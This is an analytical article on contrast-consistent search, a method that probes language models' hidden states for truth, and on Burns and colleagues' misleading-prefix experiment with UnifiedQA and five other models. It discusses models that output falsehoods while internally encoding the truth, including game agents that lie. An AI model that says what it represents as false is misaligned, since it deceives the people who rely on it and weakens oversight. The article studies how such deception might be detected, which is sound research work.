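# Contrast-consistent search under misleading prompts: the original experiment and what it shows

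## How contrast-consistent search works and how it is scored

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) gets yes-or-no answers from a language model's internal activations, without using the text the model writes or any list of correct answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS and tested it on six models. In one test, they put a block of incorrectly answered questions before every test question. In one of the six models, UnifiedQA, this made the model's own answers clearly worse but not those from CCS.

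A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state (or activation). The next layer works from these vectors, and the model's output depends on the last layer's vectors. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and leaves the model unchanged. The probes in CCS are linear, so each computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state.

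Contrast-consistent search uses a model's hidden states because developers do not train language models to output the truth. A model that learns to imitate human text can learn to repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns to write what people rate highly can learn to make errors that the raters miss. Burns and colleagues think that making models larger won't fix this, because the problem is the training objective and not a lack of ability. But information about what is true helps with predicting text, so a model may compute it internally whatever it outputs. Such information is usually called latent knowledge. Burns and colleagues give the example of agents that learn to play Diplomacy, a board game in which lying to other players is useful. Such an agent's messages would be a poor guide to the facts, but its hidden states might still encode which messages were lies.

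An ordinary probe needs someone to label a few hundred questions with the right answers before it can learn what a right answer looks like in the hidden states. People cannot supply these labels for questions they cannot judge. Instead of labels, CCS uses the fact that a clear-cut statement and its negation cannot both be true. If a network represents truth, that representation should flip between the two. Burns and colleagues expected few other features inside a language model to behave this way, which later critics disputed.

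The method also assumes that a direction in the space of the model's hidden states separates true inputs from false ones. This requires that the model can evaluate whether an input is true and that it does so while processing the input. Burns and colleagues list this as a limitation and say it is unclear when the two conditions hold.

### From a question to a prediction

CCS starts by turning a question into a contrast pair, which is two texts that differ only in the proposed answer, exactly one of which is true. For example, if the question is whether the sentiment of the film review "I loved this movie." is positive or negative, both texts contain the review and the question, but one ends with "positive" and the other with "negative". CCS has no information about which text is true. Any two mutually exclusive answers work, including "yes" and "no" or two candidate endings for a story.

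The model then processes both texts, and the experimenter records the hidden state of each text's last token, normally from the last layer. The text with the first answer is $x^+$, the text with the second is $x^-$, and their hidden states are $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.

These two vectors differ for two reasons. One text is true and the other false, which is the difference CCS is after. But one also ends in "positive" and the other in "negative", and a probe could satisfy the logic of negation perfectly well by detecting the final word. To remove that second difference, Burns and colleagues average the hidden states of all the "positive" texts, do the same for all the "negative" texts, and subtract from each hidden state the mean of its own half:

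$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

If the word "positive" shifts every hidden state by the same amount, the mean $\mu^+$ contains that shift, and subtracting the mean removes it. This leaves only each text's difference from the average text with the same ending. Burns and colleagues do the subtraction separately for each wording of the question. They also rescale the vectors, but in an earlier version of the paper they remark that CCS needs the mean subtraction to work at all, while rescaling is less essential.

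Next comes the probe. It turns a hidden state into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma\left(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, $b$ is a single constant, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training means finding a $\theta$ and a $b$ that make a certain penalty, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the contrast pairs. The loss has two parts. Writing $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the probe's outputs on the two halves of a pair, they are:

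$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is zero, so it pushes the probe to reject one answer outright. A few pairs of outputs show how the parts interact. The last column is the average that CCS uses as its predicted probability of "yes" (or of whichever answer comes first in the pair).

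| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum | "Yes" probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either loss on its own has a useless solution. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text minimizes the consistency loss, because the two probabilities always add up to one, but it has learned nothing. A probe that outputs 0 for every text minimizes the confidence loss, even though this marks both answers to every question as false. Adding the two losses together rules out both solutions.

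The confidence loss is asymmetric because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Roger (2023), in *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, calculated that a probe that gives the same output for every input therefore minimizes its loss at 0.4, not 0.5, with a loss of 0.2. This is a useful baseline, since a probe with a higher loss does worse on its own objective than a constant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, saw no reason to want the bias toward low outputs and removed it by adding $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$ to the terms in the formula's minimum.

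In practice the confidence loss seems to do more than block the 0.5 solution. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each part in turn on five datasets where CCS works well, using the model Llama-2-7b and the repaired loss. Probes with only the confidence loss still reached average accuracies between 81% and 100%. Probes with only the consistency loss managed 60% to 70%. Schouten and Bloem then closed off the 0.5 solution by other means, for instance by fixing the length of $\theta$, and the consistency loss alone still never averaged more than 77% on any of the five. Their explanation is that the confidence loss steers the probe towards directions along which the hidden states vary a lot, and in contrast pairs the difference between the two answers is often one of these. Consistency is cheap along a direction where nothing varies, because every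 output there sits near 0.5 anyway. (Their probe also lacked the constant $b$. On mean-centred data such a probe cannot output 0 for everything, which may be part of why the confidence loss did so well by itself.)

After training, CCS has two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes", namely $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. Training only encourages them to agree, so CCS takes their average:

$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p^+ + (1 - p^-)\right)$$

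For the first row of the table, this is the average of 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.85. The probe predicts "yes" if the average exceeds 0.5. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that this happens exactly when $p^+$ is larger than $p^-$, which is the same as $\theta^\top(\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-))$ being positive, since the constant $b$ cancels. The prediction therefore depends only on which half of the pair scores higher, and outputs of 0.3 and 0.2 count as "yes" just as 0.9 and 0.2 do. Fry and colleagues also found probes that classify well although their outputs cluster around 0.5, and they suggest no longer treating the outputs as probabilities at all. That seems right, and it makes the 0.85 in the example more a score than a degree of belief.

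The probe is small, so it trains quickly. Burns and colleagues run the optimization ten times from random starting weights and keep the run with the lowest loss. Choosing the run this way also requires no labels. Unless they state otherwise, they train one probe per model and dataset, using all the wordings of that dataset's questions together, and test it on held-out questions from the same dataset.

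### Which group of answers counts as true

The trained probe sorts questions into two groups, but the loss does not determine which group is "yes". As the last two rows of the table show, a probe that is right about every question and one that is wrong about every question can both reach a loss of zero. Someone has to choose which group counts as "yes", and that choice is the probe's orientation.

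Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose the probe's orientation. They computed accuracy on the test set under both orientations and reported the higher one. A probe that matches the correct answers 30% of the time therefore scores 70%, and no probe can score below 50%. Farquhar and colleagues call this step "truth-disambiguation". Roger notes that it extracts one bit of information from the test labels, so the published accuracy of CCS depends slightly on labels even though its training doesn't use them.

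The paper describes a way to identify the true and false groups without labels. Take two statements that the probe places in different groups. If the probe has sorted them correctly, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group the probe assigns to this joint statement is then the false group. The method requires a model that handles conjunctions, and Burns and colleagues present it as possible in principle. For simplicity, their evaluations used the better of the two orientations.

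*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) keeps the convention of reporting the better orientation for CCS, and also reports the best layer. Even with both choices made in its favour, CCS lost to the paper's newer unsupervised method on all three benchmarks. It scored 67% against the newer method's 77% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and 63% against 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

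### Models and datasets

The original experiment used six models with three designs. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only an encoder, a network that processes a whole text at once. GPT-J writes text from left to right, one token at a time. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have both an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer. UnifiedQA is a version of T5 trained further on question answering.

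In those last three models, a probe can use either encoder or decoder states. Burns and colleagues got encoder states by giving the encoder the whole text, including the proposed answer, and leaving the decoder empty. For decoder states, they gave the question to the encoder and the proposed answer to the decoder. Encoder states would be useless in this second setup because the encoder would receive the same input for both halves of a pair. They tried both and used whichever generally gave the lower loss, which was encoder states for T5 and UnifiedQA and decoder states for T0.

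The questions came from ten existing datasets, each of which Burns and colleagues turned into a choice between two answers.

| Task type | Dataset | The choice | Wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | IMDB | Is a film review positive or negative? | 13 |
| Sentiment | Amazon | Is a product review positive or negative? | 11 |
| Topic | AG-News | Which of two topics fits a news item? | 8 |
| Topic | DBpedia-14 | Which of two categories fits a text? | 8 |
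| Inference | RTE | Does one text imply another? | 11 |
| Inference | QNLI | Does a paragraph contain the answer to a question? | 5 |
| Story completion | COPA | Which sentence is the likelier cause or effect? | 10 |
| Story completion | Story-Cloze | Which ending fits a short story? | 9 |
| Question answering | BoolQ | Yes or no, given a passage? | 10 |
| Common sense | PIQA | Which solution to a practical problem works? | 11 |

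The researchers drew 1,000 random examples from each dataset, balanced between the two labels, except that COPA has only 500 examples. They trained on 60% of the examples, without using the labels, and tested on the other 40%, which makes 3,800 test examples across the ten datasets. Using several wordings per question helps keep the results from depending on one favorable phrasing. The paper reports 8 to 13 wordings per dataset, with an average of nine, but its appendix lists only five for QNLI.

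T0's developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets, all but RTE, and the training data included some of the test examples. This inflates the accuracy of T0's own answers, so Burns and colleagues leave it out whenever they average over models. Of the ten datasets, UnifiedQA's training data included only BoolQ. Burns and colleagues kept UnifiedQA in the averages and did not expect the overlap to have an important effect.

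### What the probe has to beat

Zero-shot accuracy measures how often the model's own choice is correct when the prompt contains no solved examples. The experimenter averages the log probabilities of the tokens in each of the two answers and takes the answer with the higher average as the model's choice. This method doesn't suit encoder-only models, so for RoBERTa and DeBERTa, Burns and colleagues first trained both models further on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and then used the difference between the probabilities for "follows" and "contradicts". The zero-shot answers for these two models therefore come from classifiers that the experimenters trained with labels.

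Raw zero-shot answers have a known weakness. A model may lean towards one label whatever the question, for example because "positive" is a commoner word than "negative", and this drags its accuracy down even if it separates the good reviews from the bad ones quite well. Calibration corrects the lean. If $l_+$ and $l_-$ are the model's scores for the two labels, the experimenter counts the answer as the first label when

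$$l_+ > l_- + \gamma$$

and sets the threshold $\gamma$ so that each label wins half the time. This takes no labels for individual questions, but it does lean on the knowledge that the datasets are balanced. Average accuracy rises from 62.8% to 67.2%. The calibrated figure is the fairer rival for CCS, and it is the one Burns and colleagues report unless they note otherwise.

The upper reference point is the supervised ceiling, the accuracy of a logistic regression trained with the correct labels. The regression is also a linear probe, and it receives the same normalized hidden states for both halves of each pair. Its accuracy estimates how much a linear probe could extract from those states with known answers.

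With no misleading text in the prompt, CCS averages 71.2% accuracy across the five models excluding T0, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot and 83.7% for the supervised ceiling. Burns and colleagues estimate that the standard error of such averages is at most 0.8 percentage points, counting only the variation from which examples were sampled. The four-point lead is therefore probably real, but it closes only about a quarter of the gap between calibrated zero-shot and the supervised ceiling. CCS accuracy also varies less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

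The results for individual models differ widely from the average. In T5, the probe scores almost 13 points higher than the model's calibrated answers, and in RoBERTa it scores two points lower. In UnifiedQA, the probe scores 82.1% and the calibrated answers score 80.4%.

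## The misleading prefix and the results for all six models

The two scores for UnifiedQA moved far apart when Burns and colleagues put the misleading prefix, a fixed block of seven questions with wrong or absurd answers, before every test question. Language models learn to imitate text whether or not it is correct, so a model that has just processed several false answers should be more likely to give another one. The researchers hoped that the prefix would have this effect even if the model internally "knows" better. The model's own accuracy would then be lower than in the regular condition, which uses the same test questions without the prefix, while the accuracy of CCS would stay about the same.

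### The seven questions

Burns and colleagues name no source for the questions, but six of the seven appear almost word for word in the prompt that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) put before the questions of their benchmark, *TruthfulQA*. Lin and colleagues took that prompt, with minor formatting changes, from the OpenAI API. Copies of OpenAI's prompt also contain the seventh question, so the prefix is almost certainly that prompt with silly answers in place of the sensible ones shown in the last column of the table.

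| Subject of the question | Answer in the prefix | Answer in the OpenAI prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy in the United States | 10 years | 78 years |
| The US president in 1955 | Abraham Lincoln | Dwight D. Eisenhower |
| That president's party | The Social Democratic Party of Germany | The Republican Party |
| The square root of banana | 42 | "Unknown" |
| How a telescope works | The eye sends out beams that return to it | Lenses or mirrors focus light |
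| Where the 1992 Olympics took place | On the moon | Barcelona |
| The number of squigs in a bonk | 3 | "Unknown" |

Two of the seven questions, the ones about the banana and the squigs, have no true answer. In the OpenAI prompt they are examples of when to decline. The answers "42" and "3" are bad because any number would be, but they aren't false in the way "Abraham Lincoln" is. That leaves five false answers for a model to imitate, and these are so far off that they resemble jokes more than mistakes or lies. Burns and colleagues describe the prefix as "egregiously incorrect or confusing" and label the condition "confusion" in some rows of their results table.

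The prefix also differs in form from the test questions. Its questions are open trivia with no accompanying text or answer options, while the test questions offer exactly two answers and mostly come with a review, a news item or a passage that contains the information needed to answer. One wording for RTE gives a sentence and asks whether it implies a second sentence, yes or no. A model that simply continued the pattern of the prefix would produce a number or an absurd phrase. It would have no particular reason to prefer "no" where "yes" is correct, and the experimenter compares only the scores of those two labels. To choose the wrong label, the model would have to infer from the seven examples the more abstract pattern that answers in this text are wrong, and apply it to a different kind of task. This is harder to believe because Burns and colleagues found that a version of the prefix with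 correct answers had a similar effect.

The same seven questions and answers come before both halves of every contrast pair, in every dataset and every wording. For encoder-decoder models, the researchers replaced line breaks in the prompts with spaces. If they did the same to the prefix, UnifiedQA received it as a single line, with only spaces separating "42" from the question about telescopes and the final "3" from the test question. That would be an odd input for any model, and perhaps especially for UnifiedQA. Lin and colleagues used the original prompt with every other model family they tested, but gave UnifiedQA each question on its own because its developers had already trained it to answer questions.

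### Accuracy with and without the prefix

Besides CCS, Burns and colleagues tested two simpler methods that also need no labels. Both start from the difference between the two normalized hidden states of each contrast pair:

$$c_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$$

If truth is the main thing that distinguishes the two texts, these differences should fall into two clusters, one for questions where the first answer is right and one for questions where the second is. One method finds the direction along which the differences vary most, called the top principal component (TPC), and sorts the questions by which side of zero they fall on. The other, bimodal salience search (BSS), looks for a direction $\theta$ along which the differences form two tight groups. It minimizes the variance within the groups relative to the total variance:

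$$L(\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{var}\{\theta^\top c_i \mid \theta^\top c_i < 0\} + \operatorname{var}\{\theta^\top c_i \mid \theta^\top c_i \geq 0\}}{\operatorname{var}\{\theta^\top c_i\}}$$

Dividing by the total variance matters because the scale of a direction in a network is partly arbitrary. A later layer can undo any stretching along a direction, so a large variance alone doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses that direction much.

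The next table gives each method's accuracy in percent, in the regular condition and with the prefix, and the change in percentage points. As before, the average leaves out T0.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | TPC | BSS | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 (+1.3) | 62.1 → 62.2 (+0.1) | 65.7 → 65.6 (−0.1) | 63.6 → 62.2 (−1.4) | 79.8 → 79.5 (−0.3) |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 (−0.8) | 78.5 → 75.4 (−3.1) | 77.0 → 77.4 (+0.4) | 77.9 → 76.5 (−1.4) | 86.1 → 86.3 (+0.2) |
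| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 (+3.2) | 61.7 → 61.2 (−0.5) | 60.8 → 61.1 (+0.3) | 61.9 → 62.0 (+0.1) | 78.1 → 79.1 (+1.0) |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 (−2.8) | 71.5 → 73.2 (+1.7) | 68.3 → 69.4 (+1.1) | 67.4 → 67.2 (−0.2) | 84.6 → 86.3 (+1.7) |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 (−9.5) | 82.1 → 83.8 (+1.7) | 78.8 → 76.7 (−2.1) | 80.0 → 83.4 (+3.4) | 89.8 → 90.1 (+0.3) |
| T0 | 90.5 → 88.2 (−2.3) | 77.6 → 75.0 (−2.6) | 65.3 → 64.6 (−0.7) | 79.0 → 74.6 (−4.4) | 90.5 → 90.3 (−0.2) |
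| Average without T0 | 67.2 → 65.4 (−1.8) | 71.2 → 71.2 (0.0) | 70.1 → 70.0 (−0.1) | 70.2 → 70.3 (+0.1) | 83.7 → 84.3 (+0.6) |

With the misleading prefix, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell by 9.5 points and that of CCS rose by 1.7, so the gap between them grew from 1.7 points to 12.9. The prefix must have done more than bias UnifiedQA towards one of the two labels, because calibration would have removed such a bias. This assumes that the researchers reset the threshold for the prefixed prompts, as the word "calibrated" implies.

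The other methods that use UnifiedQA's hidden states support the CCS result. BSS gained 3.4 points, and TPC, the crudest of the three, lost only 2.1. The supervised ceiling, which is the accuracy of a linear probe trained on the correct answers, stayed at about 90%. The hidden states therefore separated true from false as well with the prefix as without it, and that information was still there for the unsupervised probes to find. These results are for the encoder states; CCS did lose accuracy on UnifiedQA's decoder states.

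No other model shows as large an effect as UnifiedQA, which accounts for the entire fall in average zero-shot accuracy. The averages can therefore wrongly suggest that model outputs generally get worse and CCS does not. Without UnifiedQA, the average zero-shot accuracy of the remaining four models rises slightly, from 63.9% to 64.1%, while the CCS average falls from 68.5% to 68.0%. On these four models, CCS was if anything a little less robust than the outputs.

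The clearest case is DeBERTa, whose own answers lost 0.8 points while CCS lost 3.1, erasing the lead CCS had in the regular condition. In T0 the two fell by about the same amount, 2.3 and 2.6 points. GPT-J's own answers improved by 3.2 points, which counts against the idea behind the prefix, that a model will imitate wrong answers in its context. GPT-J generates text by predicting what comes next, so it should be the most likely of the six models to do this. The idea hardly applies to RoBERTa and DeBERTa, because there is no obvious reason why the classifiers that supply their "own answers" would imitate anything.

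T5 is the only other model in which the outputs got worse and CCS got better. This supports the UnifiedQA result somewhat, but it isn't very independent evidence, because UnifiedQA is a further-trained T5 and the researchers used encoder states for both models.

The original paper of December 2022 and the revision of March 2024 give the same figures for CCS and for the models' own answers, but different clustering results. Burns and colleagues originally reported that the prefix lowered the average accuracy of BSS from 69.8% to 68.6%, whereas the revision shows a slight rise. Much of the difference comes from T5, on which BSS lost 4.5 points in the original and 0.2 in the revision. The revision also raised the TPC figure for T0 in the regular condition from 58.9% to 65.3% and lowered its standard deviation over wordings from 13.0 points to 6.8. A few entries for the supervised ceiling changed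 by 0.1 or 0.2.

The two versions also describe the rescaling of the hidden states differently. In the original, the researchers divide each dimension by its own standard deviation, while in the revision they divide the whole vector by a single number based on the average length of the vectors. That could explain the new clustering figures, since TPC depends directly on how much each dimension varies. But every CCS figure is the same to the first decimal, which would be surprising if the rescaling had really changed, so the researchers probably either did not rerun CCS or had used the second kind of rescaling for it all along. The UnifiedQA result is the same in both versions.

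### How far each model could fall

Each test question has two possible answers, and each is correct half the time, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that starts at 56% can lose only six points before it does no better than guessing, however confusing the prefix is. The next table compares each model's change in accuracy with its distance from 50% in the regular condition.

| Model | Points above 50% without the prefix | Change with the prefix | Change as a share of that distance |
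|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6.0 | +3.2 | +53% |
| T5 | 8.8 | −2.8 | −32% |
| RoBERTa | 14.3 | +1.3 | +9% |
| DeBERTa | 26.3 | −0.8 | −3% |
| UnifiedQA | 30.4 | −9.5 | −31% |
| T0 | 40.5 | −2.3 | −6% |

On this measure, T5 lost as much as UnifiedQA, about a third of its advantage over guessing. The T5 figure is rough because sampling error is large relative to a loss of 2.8 points. GPT-J and RoBERTa also started too close to 50% to lose much, though both went up. This floor effect cannot explain the small losses for DeBERTa and T0. DeBERTa had 26 points to lose and lost about one, and T0 had 40 and lost about two, so the prefix barely affected their outputs.

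50% is the lowest score to expect only from a model that becomes confused, because a model that reliably chose the wrong label would score far below that. No model's average fell even to 50%. The lowest was T5's 56.0%, and UnifiedQA still answered seven questions in ten correctly after its large drop.

The claim of robustness is open to the objection that testing whether a method survives bad outputs requires bad outputs, and in five of the six models the prefix added few or none. The experiment therefore can't show whether CCS would have stayed accurate in those five models under a prefix that did mislead them. Burns and colleagues do report that most of the models resisted the prefix, but their abstract describes CCS as accurate "even when models are prompted to generate incorrect answers", and the plural "models" somewhat overstates a finding that rests on one model. The objection limits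 how far the UnifiedQA result generalizes, but it doesn't cast doubt on that result.

### Sampling error and the single prefix

For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent questions, the standard error is largest when $p$ is one half. With 3,800 test questions, this gives the bound of 0.8 points that Burns and colleagues use for their averages:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \leq \frac{1}{2\sqrt{3800}} \approx 0.008$$

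The bound ignores the fact that each question appears in several wordings, which can only make the averages steadier.

With the prefix, CCS scores 83.8% on UnifiedQA and the model's own answers score 70.9%. If the errors in these two figures were independent, the standard error of their difference would be at most about 1.15 points, and the gap of 12.9 points would be more than eleven times that. Both figures come from the same questions, so the errors are not really independent. But even if they always went in opposite directions, the gap would be about eight standard errors. Burns and colleagues use a Wald test, which compares the squared difference with the squared standard error, and find this result significant at the 0.00001 level. (Their printed formula leaves out the square on the difference. With it, and with their standard error of 0.8 points, the statistic is about 260, and 19.5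 would be enough.)

The 1.7-point gain for CCS in UnifiedQA is about one and a half standard errors by the same bound, or about two with the slightly smaller errors that go with accuracies above 80%. That is borderline at best, and the calculation leaves out chance variation from training the probe. The safe reading is that the accuracy of CCS did not fall in UnifiedQA, and there is little reason to think that the prefix improved it. The 3.1-point loss in DeBERTa has better statistical support.

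The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers depends a good deal on how the questions are worded. Its standard deviation across wordings averages 7.1 points in the regular condition and 7.8 with the prefix. At 7.1 points, two wordings chosen at random for the same dataset would typically differ by about 10 points, roughly as much as the average drop of 9.5 points caused by the prefix. For CCS the standard deviation is only 2.7 points without the prefix and 2.4 with it, and average accuracy rises by 1.7 points when the prefix is added. Burns and colleagues plot the prefix's effect on UnifiedQA for each combination of dataset and wording, of which their appendix lists 96, but they print only the averages and no figures for single datasets.

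The standard error describes how much the averages would vary with a different draw of questions from the same ten datasets, not with a different prefix. A claim about misleading prompts in general would need a sample of prompts, and this experiment used only one. This matters because such prompts don't seem to all work alike. Lin and colleagues gave the largest version of GPT-3 several prompts and found that the choice significantly affected how truthful its answers were. One prompt, meant to make the model less truthful, had three questions answered in the style of a conspiracy theorist. A model can infer a consistent speaker from those answers. The answers in the prefix used here (Lincoln in 1955, beams from the eye, Olympics on the moon) have nothing in common except that they are absurd. A prefix of plausible errors, or one with wrong answers to questions about film reviews, might have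 affected the other models, and perhaps CCS too. The main result therefore rests on one prefix and one model, though the researchers measured that case quite precisely.

### How often CCS was right and the model wrong

The idea that UnifiedQA "knows" better than it answers requires individual questions that CCS gets right and the model's output gets wrong. Burns and colleagues don't report how many there are, but the two overall accuracies set upper and lower limits on the number. With the prefix, CCS is right on 83.8% of items (an item is one question in one wording), and the output is right on 70.9%. If $a$ is the percentage of items on which both are right, CCS alone is right on $83.8 - a$ percent.

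The overlap $a$ is at most 70.9, if CCS is right on every item that the output gets right. It is at least $83.8 + 70.9 - 100 = 54.7$, because the two sets must fit within 100% of the items. CCS was therefore right where the output was wrong on between 12.9% and 29.1% of items, and the output was right where CCS was wrong on between 0% and 16.2%. If the two made their errors independently, these figures would be about 24% and 11%. Their errors probably overlap more than that, since some questions are hard, and this would put the share where only CCS was right between 13% and 24%.

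Many of these items may have nothing to do with the prefix. In the regular condition, the same calculation gives a range of 1.7% to 19.6%, which overlaps with the range for the prefix. The share could even have been the same in both conditions, for example 15%. But the balance between the two kinds of disagreement must have changed. Items where only CCS was right outnumbered items where only the output was right by 1.7% of the total without the prefix and by 12.9% with it.

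The totals also don't show whether CCS was right on the items where the prefix changed the model's output from right to wrong. At least 9.5% of items changed this way, and CCS was wrong on 16.2% of items with the prefix, so its errors could include all of them. But CCS probably got most of them right, since it would be a strange coincidence if it failed on exactly these items and did better on the others to compensate. Checking this would require comparing the probe's answer on each item with the model's outputs with and without the prefix.

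## Whether the prefix made the model say what it knew to be false

UnifiedQA's outputs and hidden states disagreed with each other more when the prefix was present. Concluding that the model "knew" the right answers but said something else requires assuming that the prefix made it imitate wrong answers. Burns and colleagues hoped it would, but strange text can lower accuracy in other ways, and their checks did not establish the cause.

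### Four ways a prefix can lower accuracy

A prefix of wrong answers can lead the model to continue the pattern and answer wrongly too. It can also make the model worse at processing the question, since unfamiliar text before a question may do this to any model, whether the text is true or false. Or it can add noise to the choice between the two labels. If the prefix makes some other kind of answer more likely, the model may give both labels a tiny probability, and the ranking of two very unlikely words may not mean much. Finally, a prompt can instruct the model to answer wrongly. The seven questions contain no such instruction, but some prompts in later experiments do.

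These effects predict different accuracies on questions with two possible answers:

| Effect | Accuracy when the effect is very strong | Same prefix with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of wrong answers | Far below 50% | No fall |
| Distraction by unfamiliar text | About 50% | A similar fall |
| Noise in the choice between labels | About 50% | A similar fall |
| Instruction to answer wrongly | Far below 50% | The same fall, if the instruction stays |

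Suppose a model's usual accuracy is $a$, and imitation makes it give the opposite of its usual answer on a random share $q$ of the questions. Its new accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,a + q\,(1-a)$$

Complete imitation ($q = 1$) would have taken UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 19.6%. If the prefix instead turns a random share $r$ of the answers into coin flips, the new accuracy is

$$(1-r)\,a + \tfrac{r}{2}$$

and this can never fall below 50%. UnifiedQA's 70.9% fits either formula, with $q$ at about 16% or $r$ at about 31%. The figure rules out wholesale imitation, but it can't distinguish a model that imitates falsehood on one question in six from one that guesses on almost one in three.

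Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested for imitation by checking whether accuracy fell below 50%, the level expected from guessing. Their prompts contained demonstrations, which are solved examples of the task, with every label flipped, so that a positive review was labelled "negative". A model that follows the demonstrations scores below 50% on new items, while one that relies on the ordinary meaning of the labels stays above it. With 16 flipped examples per class, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%. Google's PaLM models went as low as 31%, but versions of PaLM with extra training on instructions did not fall below 50%. UnifiedQA also had extra training, on questions with correct answers, so it may not be prone to imitation.

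Wrong labels can also make answers random without making them systematically false. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models received inverted demonstrations, and 51.6% of their answers on IMDB matched the inverted label, about what coin flips would give. (The paper makes much of the fact that no answer matched both the true label and the inverted one. No answer to a two-way question could.)

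### The control with correct answers

Burns and colleagues also tried the prefix with correct answers in place of the incorrect ones, and the models behaved in a qualitatively similar way. In their appendix, they write that this makes "the actual interpretation of the effect of this prefix ambiguous". In a footnote to the main text, they suggest that the prefix may lower accuracy because it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the text the model is used to.

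They print no numbers for this control, and "qualitatively similar" could cover quite different results. If $A$ is UnifiedQA's accuracy with the corrected prefix, the drop of 9.5 points splits into two parts:

$$80.4 - 70.9 = (80.4 - A) + (A - 70.9)$$

The first part is the effect of having such a prefix at all, and the second is the effect of its answers being wrong. If $A$ was 71%, falsity contributed almost nothing. If it was 75%, falsity contributed 4.1 points, or over 40% of the drop, and someone looking at a plot might still call the two prefixes similar. The paper also doesn't specify the corrected answers to the questions about the banana and the squigs, which have no correct answers, or report how CCS did with the corrected prefix. Some imitation therefore remains possible, but the control is the paper's only direct test of imitation, and its result is evidence against imitation.

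Whatever caused the drop, CCS was still more accurate than UnifiedQA's own answers. But the cause affects what the result shows about lying. A model that imitates wrong answers while its hidden states encode the right ones is at least a rough stand-in for a model that lies. If the odd text simply disrupted UnifiedQA's answers, the case is more like a faulty output, and a probe that finds the right answer despite a faulty output may not find it when a model lies. Burns and colleagues say they did not test CCS on models that actively lie or deceive, because they knew of no existing set-up for doing so.

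### The most likely words on IMDB

Burns and colleagues admit the ambiguity, then offer one piece of evidence for imitation. They averaged UnifiedQA's next-token probabilities over all examples from the IMDB film reviews and plotted the 100 most likely tokens with and without the prefix.

Without the prefix, the two most likely tokens are the labels "positive" and "negative", and variants such as "Positive" and "Neg" also rank high. With the prefix, most of the likely tokens are unrelated to sentiment, and many are numbers. The two labels are still among the top 100, but their synonyms are gone. Burns and colleagues note that several answers in the prefix contain numbers ("10 years", "42" and "3"). They see this as some evidence that the prefix makes the model output false text by imitating its context "in a meaningful sense".

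The plot does show some imitation, since the model seems to have picked up that answers in this text are often numbers. But "42" doesn't answer whether a review is positive, so it isn't a false answer. The false answer for a positive review is "negative", and a model could put nearly all its probability on numbers and still rank "positive" above "negative" for every positive review.

The averaging also hides whether the prefix made UnifiedQA give wrong labels. Because the two labels are equally common, the average probability of each would hardly change even if the prefix made the model swap them on every review. To detect imitation of falsehood, the researchers would have had to plot positive and negative reviews separately, or plot the probability of the wrong label.

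The plot also doesn't include the prefix with correct answers, which would be the natural comparison. A true answer such as "78 years" contains a number too. The plot does support noise as an explanation. With the prefix, UnifiedQA gives little probability to either label, so the experimenter is comparing the scores of two unlikely words. That comparison may well be less reliable, which would explain a moderate fall in accuracy towards 50% without any tendency to say false things. But the plot covers only one dataset out of ten, and Burns and colleagues don't show whether accuracy fell most where the labels became least likely.

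### Wrong labels in ordinary demonstrations

Burns and colleagues consider their control consistent with the work of Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), who found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that the labels in demonstrations often matter surprisingly little. Min and colleagues tested six language models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

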